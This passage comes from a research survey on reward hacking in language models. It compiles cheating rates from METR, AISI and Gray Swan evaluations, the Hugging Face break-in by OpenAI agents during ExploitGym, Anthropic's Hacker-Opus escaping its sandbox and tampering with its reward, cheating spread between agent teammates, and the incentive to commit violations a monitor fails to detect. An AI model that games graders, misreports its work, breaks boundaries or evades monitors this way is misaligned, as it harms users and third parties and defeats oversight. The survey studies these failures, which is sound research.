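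The survey takes its evidence from existing studies and fits it into this framework. Gao's curves fit well, since the gold score fell under optimisation and fell less with larger reward models. The survey presents the hypothesis as an explanation of why reward hacking gets worse as models become more capable, but other results are harder to reconcile with this. Gao's larger policy model exploited the proxy no more than the smaller one did, and Eshuijs and colleagues found that the effect of size could be in either direction.

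Compression alone also doesn't make a reward unsafe, because premise 4 requires that training be able to reach behaviour that scores higher and is worse. Zhang's models trained on test suites with real gaps and lost almost nothing. To make the hypothesis more precise, its proponents would need to say in advance which compressions will cause harm.

Parris (May 2026) proposed a narrower explanation in *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity*. People may dislike an answer because it is false, slow, badly formatted or openly uncertain. *Semantic reward collapse* is the merging of these complaints into one score. Parris suggests that models then learn to hide uncertainty, because the score doesn't distinguish admitting ignorance from being wrong.

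Suppose a rater takes off 1 point when a model answers "I don't know" and 2 points for a false answer, but notices only one false answer in four. A false answer then loses 0.5 points on average, so guessing scores higher than answering "I don't know", even if every guess is wrong.

Parris's evidence is informal. While checking software written by AI, Parris repeatedly found code that hid errors, called functions that didn't exist or presented placeholders as finished work. Parris says these observations don't prove the idea and could have many other causes, including the models' training data.

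A reward model that outputs a single score can still learn separate penalties for falsehood and bad formatting, given enough comparisons, because its input is the whole answer. One comparison doesn't show which fault the rater had in mind. In the example, the problem comes from the missed errors and the size of the penalties, so it would remain even if the rater scored each kind of fault separately.

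Parris proposes keeping separate scores for factual quality, usefulness, format and uncertainty, and protecting honest uncertainty from being sacrificed to improve the other scores. Someone must still decide how much each score counts, because one answer may be better on one score and worse on another. OpenAI already had several reward signals when it updated GPT-4o, and it attributed the failure to the balance between them. Parris predicts that models trained with separate scores would state their confidence more accurately without becoming much less helpful, but leaves the experiment to others.

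## Cheating by frontier models in tests and incidents

Developers of frontier models, the most capable models of their time, rarely publish the rewards they train on, so outsiders can't compare those rewards with what the developers wanted. But outsiders can give a trained model a task and see whether it cheats. Most public statistics on "reward hacking" by frontier models come from tests of this kind, in which the model receives no reward.

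### Exploiting a reward and cheating on a task

*Confusion around the term reward hacking*, a forum post, argues that the term covers two different phenomena. In *misspecified-reward exploitation*, a model learns behaviour that its training rewarded but its developers did not want, as OpenAI's racing boat did and, if OpenAI's account of its flattery is right, GPT-4o did too. In *task gaming*, a model cheats on a task stated in its prompt. In one of the post's examples, a user asks for a haiku about nature and says it will be scored on its syllables and number of nature-related words. The answer begins "Tree tree tree tree tree", which has the right five syllables and only nature words.

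| | Exploiting a training reward | Task gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy | The reward function used in training | A check that the model knows about, such as a set of tests |
| Intent | The developer's | The user's |
| Did training push the proxy up? | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Evidence needed | Knowledge of the training reward | A record of what the model did |

Flawed training rewards and cheating often occur together. If overwriting a test file earns reward in training, a model may learn to do it and later overwrite a user's tests. But a reward model that favours flattery can teach flattery even when there is no test to cheat on. Cheating may also arise without a flawed reward. One post mentions speculation that a sound reward could teach a model persistence, which might lead it to cheat when it gets stuck. Experiments have also produced task gaming in models whose training labels were all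 correct.

Catching a model cheating therefore doesn't establish that its training reward was wrong. In a footnote to *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR notes that the model gets no reward for its scores on METR's tests. METR treats the cheating as evidence that cheating earned reward in similar situations during training. NIST, the US standards agency, says more cautiously that models may have had chances to learn such strategies in training, so evaluators need to look for loopholes in their own tasks. In a comment under *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, the post's author finds METR's explanation plausible but says that METR's results don't rule out others.

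### Models that can say what the user wanted

METR tested o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, on tasks in software development and AI research. In one task, o3 had to write a program that would do a certain calculation quickly on a graphics chip. Its program found the correct answer that the scoring system had already worked out, and used that instead of doing the calculation. The program also kept the scoring system from timing it properly, so it seemed to run almost infinitely fast. The score depended on a correct answer and a short running time, whereas the user wanted a faster way to calculate.

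After o3 had produced one plan to cheat, METR asked it 10 times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. The CoastRunners agent could not have answered such a question, since it had no concept of races or of what people meant the game to be. Ignorance could explain that agent's behaviour, but it can't explain a cheat that the model itself identified as contrary to what the user wanted.

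This is consistent with how reinforcement learning works, because a model's knowledge of what people want affects its reward only by changing what it does. A model can therefore learn both to describe the user's intention accurately and to act against it, if both have earned reward. METR's tests can't show that this happened to o3, because OpenAI has not published the rewards it used.

METR added different instructions to one task and ran o3 20 times with each. Telling the model to solve the task as intended, or not to cheat, made almost no difference, and it still planned to cheat in most runs. It also cheated in 14 of 20 runs when the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences. METR acknowledges that these prompts were somewhat contrived and that the model may have noticed this.

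On some other tasks, o3 reliably said that its cheating was in line with what the user wanted. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) that newer models described their attempted cheating as wrong less than half the time, and often said that the rules allowed it. AISI suggests that some of them may have genuinely misunderstood.

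Evidence from written reasoning is similarly mixed. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) found that models that show their reasoning explicitly justified the cheating in 72% of the runs where they cheated, usually as a way to save time or effort. One model invented the results of a machine learning experiment and described this as "prioritizing producing a valid submission given time constraints". The model may have seen nothing wrong with this or been making excuses. But AISI also observed runs in which a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway, and misunderstanding is a poor explanation for those.

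Another possibility is that models treat the tests as a game in which unconventional solutions are welcome. METR raises this for cybersecurity tasks in particular, since these already ask for hacking. People who attempted METR's tasks had a financial incentive to score well, and METR knows of only one who cheated the way the models did. People also had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, which a few did.

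### How often models cheated

METR found that o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a collection of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, it cheated in about 30% of runs, and on one of those problems it eventually cheated in every run. METR offers several possible reasons for the difference. In RE-Bench the model could read the whole scoring function, which made it easier to bypass and may have given the model the idea. The problems were also harder, and different software connected the model to its tools. A cheating rate therefore applies only to a model on a particular set of tasks.

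AISI's tests ask a model to find a *flag*, a hidden string of letters and numbers, by breaking into a simulated computer system. The model may hack, but only within stated limits. AISI counts any attempt to go beyond those limits as cheating, whether or not it succeeds. Examples include searching the internet for the solution and attacking the machine that runs the test. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gives the rates, each from 475 runs:

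| Model | Developer | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

If the runs were independent, chance alone could move each rate by about 3 points either way. That is too little to explain the gap between the highest and lowest rates, but it could easily explain the order of the three OpenAI models. AISI found no clear relationship between how capable a model is and how often it cheats, and concludes that the details of training matter a great deal.

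A setup error made one of AISI's tests impossible. The model attempting it persisted and tried to get into AISI's test systems from an outside service, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against a less secure system.

Thaman tested 13 models on tasks that all have an honest solution, such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up a program. In one run of a task that requires finding certain entries in a 50-megabyte log, o3 noticed a file of ready-made answers that belonged to the grading system and copied them. Its answer was correct, but the run counted as an exploit under Thaman's rules. The instructions did not mention the file, so a user who only wanted the entries might not call this cheating.

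Cheating rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 11.8% for o3 and 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, built on the same base model as R1-Zero, had a rate of only 0.6%. V3 learned mainly from examples of good answers, while R1-Zero learned by reinforcement learning. The difference in their rates suggests that reinforcement learning increased the cheating, but the models' training differed in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect. It also doesn't show that R1-Zero's reward was wrong.

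Thaman's lowest exploit rates look more precise than they are. According to the paper, each model attempted at most 60 separately scored steps in each of four groups of tasks, plus 35 longer chains of steps. One exploit in 95 attempts is about 1%, so it is unclear how one model's rate for a group could be as low as the 0.3% the paper reports. A safer reading is that models with low rates used few exploits or none.

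The newest figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Its test covers 20 models and measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes three kinds of cheating that count: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. For example, one agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

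Gray Swan reports cheating rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol, and 8.0% and 18.6% for two of Google's Gemini 4 models. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, adds 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. These rates are quite uncertain, and Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5. Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself, but it also sells private ones to AI developers.

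### Why the rates are not comparable

The evaluators gave different models different tasks and counted different things, so the figures of 14.1% in July and 0.8% in December are not evidence that cheating fell.

| Evaluator | Task | What counts as cheating | Rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Software and AI research | Exploiting the scoring code or the task setup | o3: 0.7% on HCAST, 100% on one RE-Bench problem |
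| AISI | Hacking a simulated system within limits | Any attempt to go beyond the limits | 7.8% to 14.1% |
| Thaman | Data work and programming with an honest solution | Six kinds of exploit | 0% to 13.9% |
| Gray Swan | Ordinary tasks for agents | Tampering, undermining the goal or crossing a boundary | 0.8% to 62.8% |

Even a single set of runs can yield very different cheating rates, depending on whether the rate is a share of all runs or only of passes. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and audited every run. Without a warning against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of runs on average, 26.1% honestly and 15.4% by cheating. Cheating therefore accounted for 37.1% of passes, which is the figure Kouremetis emphasises.

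Kouremetis contrasts this rate with the 0.3% that NIST found in logs from Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. Part of the gap arises because Kouremetis divided by passes instead of all logs, and the models also differed. In NIST's published examples of Cybench cheating, agents found flags or walkthroughs online. NIST identified three such cases for GPT-5, one for o3 and none for the nine or so older or smaller models it checked. Kouremetis also counted cases where models read the flag from the evaluation system itself.

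The same model can also cheat at quite different rates depending on whether the test states its rules. When Kouremetis told the models to solve the tasks legitimately and finally warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the overall tendency to cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. However, four models cheated more after a warning, and some of the remaining cheating shifted from web searches to probing the test system. METR's instructions had made almost no difference to o3.

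All these counts also leave out undetected cheating. METR used two methods to look for cheating in one set of runs by an older Claude model. Checking unusually high scores found three cases, and having a language model read the runs found four. Only two cases were found by both, so each method missed at least one, and both may have missed others. Thaman checked 50 runs that the automatic rules had passed and found no cheating. But a sample that small can't rule out cheating in as many as 6% of such runs, which is more than the reported rate for most of the 13 models.

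*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids some of this uncertainty by planting shortcuts in tasks so that a program can detect when a model takes one. The count is reliable for the planted shortcuts, but a model may find others.

The only evidence from ordinary use is public complaints. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents, 217 of which a language model labelled as reward hacking. Nobody has verified the reports. They also can't be used to calculate a rate of misbehaviour, because nobody knows how many runs had no problems.

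### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models cheated on a test by attacking another company. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to exploit a flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a flag. To measure their full ability, OpenAI had reduced the safeguards that normally make its models refuse such work. It ran the test in an environment without direct internet access, but the models got online and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They took test solutions from Hugging Face's production database (OpenAI, 2026).

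The stated goal was to find the flag by exploiting the given software, and the score depended on the flag. OpenAI wanted to learn how well the models could attack that software, which a stolen solution can't show, and to do so without harming anyone else. An internal research model that was never meant for release did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, played a smaller part.

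OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes some of the models' reasoning. One agent noted that it was attacking an outside company and wrote "This is arguably unauthorized", then added "Yet goal solution". Like o3 in METR's tests, this agent could recognise the problem but continued anyway.

The break-in didn't improve the score. Most of the agents had already obtained the correct flag through other cheating. Some had read the benchmark's paper and code online and learned that its grader also checked whether a model had exploited the intended flaw. They kept attacking Hugging Face, in many cases for days, to satisfy this second check, but OpenAI's version of the grader didn't include it. A designer who examined only OpenAI's scoring rule would have found nothing in it that favoured the break-in over the earlier cheating.

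OpenAI also disclosed details about training, which developers seldom do. In a training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files or grading code and probed the limits of their tools. Training then reinforced this behaviour, which OpenAI says may have made the model more inclined to do similar things in the test. In a separate example, an agent that had to recreate a software package found a way to access the original, copied it into its submission and received a high reward.

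The copied package is direct evidence that cheating earned training reward, unlike the counts from outside evaluators. By the classification used earlier, however, it was mainly an environment bug rather than a clear case of semantic misalignment. The agent succeeded because the environment gave it a route to the original package. Rewarding a package that works like the original is a reasonable way to reward recreating it, and that reward would have been usable with the route removed.

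Hard tasks also contributed. The 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved. During the incident, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged messages about their work, and 93% of the tasks they discussed were among those 198. A model that can't solve a task honestly scores zero unless it gets the flag by cheating. OpenAI lists persistence on seemingly impossible tasks as a separate cause, alongside reward hacking, unauthorised communication and the agents' habit of adopting one another's goals, but doesn't say how much each contributed.

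### Reading the low rates of late 2026

Gray Swan measured a cheating rate of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, which is good evidence that a highly capable agent can work through varied tasks with very little detectable cheating. Gemini 3.8 Flash was caught cheating in most runs of the same test, so the scenarios clearly offer shortcuts and the evaluators can recognise at least some of them. Faisal reports that the rate fell from 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% for its successor, Opus 5.5. Making models more capable therefore does not inevitably lead to frequent cheating.

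An average over 25 scenarios can hide a serious weakness in one of them. A model that cheated in every run of a single scenario and never in the others would have a rate of 4%, about the same as Opus 5.5's. A developer whose product resembled that one scenario would see constant cheating. The average also gives the same weight to every incident, whether the agent deletes a colleague's file or breaks into another company. Even at a rate of 0.8%, an agent that carried out a million such tasks would cheat about 8,000 times.

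Models that rarely cheat on manageable tasks may cheat more on harder ones. Thaman made harder versions of the tasks, with the same opportunities to cheat but roughly twice as many steps in a typical honest solution. All 13 models cheated more often on these versions. The two Claude models that had never cheated on the standard versions cheated in 1.8% and 1.2% of cases. Either result alone could be chance, but an increase across all 13 models is very unlikely to be. Working in groups may also raise the rate. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) found that agents that rarely cheated alone mostly did so after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat.

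In 2025, METR warned against treating a fall in visible cheating as reassuring, because the developer may have penalised cheating that a monitor caught in training, which can teach a model to evade the monitor. METR thought it fortunate that o3's cheating was blatant, and wrote that evaluators would need to look more carefully if such cheating disappeared. It preferred to use the monitor to find loopholes and then close them. Thaman's results support this approach for known loopholes. Closing them in the benchmark, for instance by protecting the grader's files, cut the average rate of cheating from 6.5% to 0.8% and left the models' success rate almost unchanged.

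A cheating rate as low as 0.8% can have several causes. The developer may have corrected the training rewards, penalised the kinds of cheating that its monitors recognise, or separately taught the model to follow users' intentions while leaving faulty rewards in place. Outsiders can't tell which of these happened without seeing the training rewards.

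## Whether the mismatch is the root cause of misbehaviour

A common claim about reward hacking is that its root cause is the mismatch between the reward and what the designer wants. Researchers who run the training themselves can test this claim by changing the reward, the training situations or the prompt one at a time and seeing which change alters a model's behaviour. The claim is hard to assess as it stands, because "root cause" can mean several things.

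Calling the mismatch the root cause of misbehaviour could mean that it is *necessary*, so a model trained on a correct reward would not misbehave. It could mean that the mismatch is *sufficient*, so a model trained hard enough on a wrong reward always will. Or it could mean that the reward is the best place to *intervene*, because correcting it prevents more misbehaviour than any other change. One of these can be true without the others. Smoking, for example, is neither necessary nor sufficient for lung cancer, since some people who never smoked get it and most smokers don't, but keeping people from smoking prevents more cases than anything else.

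### A correct reward and the wrong goal

CoinRun is a video game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the coin and 0 otherwise, so the reward matches the task the designers intended. The character starts at the left end of the level, and in the standard game the coin is always at the right end. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Di Langosco et al., 2021) trained an agent on these levels and then put the coin in random places. The agent generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

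This is goal misgeneralisation, and the update rule in the opening section explains why training doesn't prevent it. If a whole run counts as one action, the agent can choose to head either for the coin or for the right-hand wall. In the standard levels both choices earn 1, so the average reward is also 1, $R - \bar{R}$ is 0, and neither choice becomes more likely. If the coin is somewhere else in one level out of 10, and an agent heading for the wall misses it there, that choice averages only 0.9. Heading for the coin still earns 1, so training starts to favour it.

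Di Langosco and colleagues found that the agent pursued the coin more reliably when they randomised its position in more of the training levels. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and found that scattering the coins over the last 20% of the level in training was enough for the agent to later go for coins anywhere. Both teams fixed the problem without changing the reward.

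CoinRun's reward function scores every level correctly, including those where the agent fails, so using it to score the test runs would reveal the failure. The StarCraft reward for damaging shields, by contrast, would have kept giving high scores to agents that never won. Someone who thinks misbehaviour requires a mismatch could argue that rewarding an agent only in levels with the coin on the right amounts to rewarding it for going right, but that doesn't account for this difference.

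The agent's learned goal was also less clear-cut than "go right". Running to the end of a level collects many coins by accident, so a raw success rate is weak evidence that the agent was pursuing the coin. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent, and that the difference may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level the agent jumped against the right-hand wall forever with the coin in plain view behind it. A modified agent called ACE reached 65.42%. Its developers call this a more than two-fold improvement, which is true of the margin over the baseline (9.92 points against 3.63) but not of the success rate. Di Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than one that ignored it completely would, so training on a correct reward had apparently taught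 it a little about the coin, though far too little.

### Honest answers and suspicious reasoning

CoinRun's training levels left the goal ambiguous. *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* (2025) avoids that ambiguity because its training and test problems came from the same collection. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini short programming problems, each with some visible tests, one of them wrong. One problem asked for the smallest of three numbers, but its faulty test expected 20 for the inputs 10, 20 and 0. To pass every test, a program had to recognise the faulty test's input and return the wrong answer, which the researchers counted as a hack.

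They first told the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case its solution, and 28% of its programs were hacks. They then sampled 10 answers to each problem, kept honest ones, used a language model to discard any remaining hacks, and checked the result by hand. This left 146 examples of reasoning followed by an honest program. They trained one copy of the model to imitate these examples with the original prompt, and another with the request to special-case removed from the prompt. For comparison, they also trained copies on hacks.

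| Training examples | Request for hacks kept | Request for hacks removed |
|---|---|---|
| Honest programs only | Less hacking than before training | More hacking than before training |
| Hacks only | Slightly more than honest programs with the request removed | The most hacking |

Although the copy trained without the request imitated only honest programs, it hacked more than the original model. The reasoning that came before the programs probably explains this. Half of the examples mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that a test was wrong. With the request removed, the model learned to think about passing the tests without being asked.

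The examples might instead have carried a hidden signal that only GPT-4o-mini could pick up, so the researchers also trained other models on them. GPT-4o hacked more afterwards, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked a lot, hacked less. For every model, though, removing the request led to more hacking than keeping it.

The researchers say this mechanism is almost certainly not why frontier models cheat today. They used imitation instead of reinforcement learning, and the suspicious reasoning came from a prompt that asked for hacks. They also didn't train a model on the programs alone, which would have shown how much of the effect comes from the reasoning. But the experiment shows that training on correctly labelled outcomes can still make a model more inclined to cheat.

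One could defend the claim that misbehaviour requires a mismatch by saying that the designer's intent covered the reasons for an answer as well as the answer, so the labels were wrong after all. But this makes the claim very hard to test, because for any misbehaviour we could find some unstated wish that the labels left out. The researchers similarly note in a footnote that if reward hacking means exploiting a misspecified reward, then it comes from imperfect labels by definition.

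A model can also learn misbehaviour from another model. Koghuashvili (2026), in *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation*, started with a version of Qwen3.5-9B that had been trained to favour gambles and sometimes rationalised breaking a rule against them. Other models trained to imitate its answers learned to rationalise in the same way. This could happen even when every training example was a dilemma in which both options were allowed, so no answer broke a rule. The student models were not rewarded for gambling, but their teacher had learned the habit from training that favoured gambles, so a bad incentive still contributed indirectly.

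### Cheating copied from a teammate

Vaid elicited cheating from agents without training them. All the agents used released models with fixed weights, and their instructions forbade cheating. Each programming problem had a faulty test that correct code would fail. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the test.

When agents running gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Others worked in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, each marked accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

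Vaid considers two explanations. The word "accepted" may act as permission, or the cheat may show the agent how to pass a test that no correct program can pass. In support of the first, 30 of 68 agents working alone, with no cheat to copy, cheated after reading one sentence stating that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents with an empty record cheated. In support of the second, 59 of 172 agents that saw cheats also cheated, even though an AI reviewer had read the code and rejected all but one of the 172 cheats.

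Small changes to what the agents read had large effects:

| Change | Agents that cheated without it | Agents that cheated with it |
|---|---|---|
| A line reporting that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 96% | 68% |
| Removing the sentence about acceptance from the record | 96% | 81% |
| A message from the cheat's author endorsing it | 64% | 63% |
| A warning from an honest teammate | 64% | 21% |

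Since the weights never changed, a flawed training reward can't explain why the same model cheated in one condition and not in the other, though it might explain why the model was so easily led to cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 saw the same kind of accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, and Vaid suggests that differences in alignment training may be part of the reason. The experiments also contained a mismatch of their own, because the faulty test was a proxy that didn't capture the user's intent. They show that a model can start cheating without any new error in its training reward, but they can't show that a model with an entirely sound training history would do the same.

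The copied habit also carried over only weakly to a fresh agent. In the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. By contrast, a habit learned in training stays in the weights and affects every later conversation.

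### What reward does to a policy

Alex Turner, who suggested the experiment with perfect labels, sees its result as support for an argument that Turner and Quintin Pope developed in 2022, *Reward is not the optimization target*. Turner argues that reward is better understood as a chisel that shapes the agent than as the thing a trained agent wants, which is how people often describe it. When an agent gets a reward, the learning algorithm strengthens the computations that led to it. An agent rewarded for putting rubbish away may therefore learn to do that without ever trying to seize the button that delivers the reward. Turner compares this with evolution, which selected human genes for reproduction but did not produce people who try to have as many children as possible.

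The update rule in the opening section is consistent with this. The rule uses the reward $R$ to change the probabilities of actions, but it doesn't give the agent a goal of increasing $R$. The CoastRunners boat circled the lagoon because doing so had earned points before, and we don't need to suppose that it wanted points.

If Turner is right, we can't work out from a model's rewards alone what it has learned. Two models can earn the same rewards for different reasons, and training then strengthens different habits in them. A wrong reward still matters, because it determines which behaviours training strengthens once they occur.

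Readers of the post raised two objections. The first was that researchers had discussed policies that earn high reward for the wrong reasons well before 2022, in work on goal misgeneralisation and deceptive models. The second was that the experiment supports a claim about what the model writes more directly than it supports Turner's claim about the computations inside the model. Training on written reasoning clearly makes similar writing more likely, but the learning algorithm may find an easier way to produce the same words through different computations.

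Turner also doesn't rule out that some models come to pursue reward. The claim is only that training on a reward doesn't automatically produce such a model.

### One reward, two prompts

Earlier experiments suggest that a mismatch is not sufficient for misbehaviour, even when a model is trained hard on the wrong reward. Training on leaky tests barely hurt Zhang's models, and the models that Egashira and colleagues trained did not exploit a blind spot that would have earned them reward only half the time. When a model does learn to exploit its reward, the damage can stay narrow or spread.

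MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied a model that had learned to hack its training environments. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the model then misbehaved well beyond those environments. When researchers asked it to help write code for the safety study itself, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment. After further training on human feedback, the model behaved well in chat but remained misaligned when programming.

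The researchers then changed the system prompt used in training to present the exploits as permitted, a technique known as *inoculation prompting*. The reward function stayed the same and still rewarded cheating, but the training generalised less to wider sabotage and deceit. Prompts that strictly forbade hacking made those behaviours more likely.

A plausible explanation is that a model rewarded for a forbidden exploit learns a general habit of defying instructions, while one rewarded for a permitted exploit has followed them. In October 2025, Anthropic reported a related result from imitation training. A model trained on demonstrations of test hacking did not learn to hack when the training prompts asked for hacks. In the experiment with perfect labels, models trained on hacks also cheated less if the request for hacks had stayed in the prompt.

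These results are evidence against the view that a flawed reward function by itself determines how a model will behave, but weaker evidence against the broader idea that mismatch matters. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes inoculation as reducing the discrepancy between intended and rewarded behaviour. The prompt did this by changing the stated intent to fit the reward. It did not fulfil the developer's actual wish for a model that doesn't cheat, and the paper adds that inoculation can still lead to undesirable generalisation.

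### A model trained on exploitable environments

The most direct evidence for the root-cause claim comes from an Anthropic study of August 2026, *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*. *Anthropic Deliberately Trained an Extremely Misaligned, Reward-Seeking AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the researchers trained a model of the same class as Claude Opus with large-scale reinforcement learning on many production environments that they knew were vulnerable to reward hacks. They consider this a plausible stand-in for an ordinary training run in which Anthropic had made no significant effort to prevent and detect hacking.

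The resulting "Hacker-Opus" went far beyond exploiting its training environments. In simulated tests, it escaped from its sandbox, took login credentials and attacked systems inside and outside the company to get an answer key. It was willing to tamper with its own reward function. It also gave advice on building biological weapons when a researcher asked, although this has no obvious connection with passing tests.

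The environments came from production training, so the study is closer to commercial practice than one using a verifier that rewards the word "python". It shows that exploitable rewards, at scale, can produce severe and general misbehaviour. It can't show that such rewards are necessary for that misbehaviour, and the inoculation results suggest that even this outcome may depend partly on how the training prompts described the exploits. The researchers also selected environments for their flaws. How much similar misbehaviour a typical run would produce depends on what share of its environments have similar flaws and how easily the model finds them.

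### Measuring the pull of the grader

Hacker-Opus would tamper with its reward, but that alone doesn't establish what it was pursuing. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, devised a way to measure *reward-seeking*, which is acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards, even against the wishes of users or developers. A model that follows the grader behaves the same as one that follows its developer whenever the grader and developer agree, so the researchers lead the model to believe that the two disagree.

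They write thousands of artificial documents, such as news articles, style guides and research papers, describing a world in which the grader prefers one thing and another authority prefers the opposite. They train one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. Then they give both copies the same tasks. In Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the work, the *grader gap* for a behaviour $f$ is

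$$\text{gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

The first term is how often the model does $f$ when it believes the grader $G$ prefers $f$ and the other authority $D$ prefers the opposite. The second term is the same rate with the preferences swapped. A model that ignores both authorities has a gap of about zero, and one that always sides with the grader has a gap of 100 percentage points.

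In one of their tests, a model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then gets a coding task that it can't finish without the tool. Here $f$ is breaking the promise. The researchers tested an early and a late checkpoint (saved versions of the model) from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty | Broke the promise when the preferences were swapped | Grader gap |
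|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Højmark and colleagues use odds instead of percentages for most of their comparisons, because a rate that is already near 0% or 100% can't get much closer to that limit. At the early checkpoint, the odds of breaking the promise were about twice as high when the model believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task. At the late checkpoint, they were about 68 times as high.

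The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before reading any documents, so learning that the grader rewarded finishing the task changed little. The large change came when the model learned that the grader rewarded honesty and became honest. This is also worrying, because the model's honesty seems to depend on a belief about the grader that could later change.

In earlier attempts, the documents described only one authority, and the models tended to assume that the others agreed with it. One model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain coding style, inferred that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. Describing two opposed authorities solved this problem. Højmark and colleagues tested the improved method on three models they had trained to please a particular authority, and it correctly identified the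 authority each time on a set of short Python tasks. They also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to hack rewards. Its average grader gap on a harmless coding-style choice was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A reward-hacking version of Kimi K2.5 changed much less.

In the o3 run, the grader gap for coding style also trended upwards over training on average across 14 sets of tasks, though the strength of the trend varied between tasks. Gaps between other pairs of authorities changed comparatively little. The trend may not be general, since *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiers, and did not find the effect. Olmo may have had less of the kind of training that teaches a model about its graders,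 but nobody has tested that explanation.

The grader gap measures reward-seeking, which a model could learn from a correct reward as well as from a wrong one. Suppose a grader agrees with the developer on 95 tasks out of 100 and rewards the opposite of what the developer wants on the other five. A model that does what the developer wants earns 95 points, and one that follows the grader earns 100, so training favours the model that follows the grader. If the developer corrects the grader, both models earn 100 and training favours neither. Correcting the reward therefore removes an incentive for reward-seeking, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will learn to do what the developer wants.

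### When breaking a rule pays

In *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, Baum (2026) analyses a common mismatch. An agent earns reward for accomplishing a mission and loses reward when a monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. The developer wants no violations, but the reward penalises only those the monitor detects.

As a simple illustration, let $M$ be the reward for success and $F$ the penalty for a detected violation. The agent succeeds with probability $q_v$ if it breaks the rule and $q_r$ if it respects the rule, and the monitor detects a violation with probability $d$. Breaking the rule earns more on average if

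$$q_v M - dF > q_r M, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad d < \frac{(q_v - q_r)\,M}{F}$$

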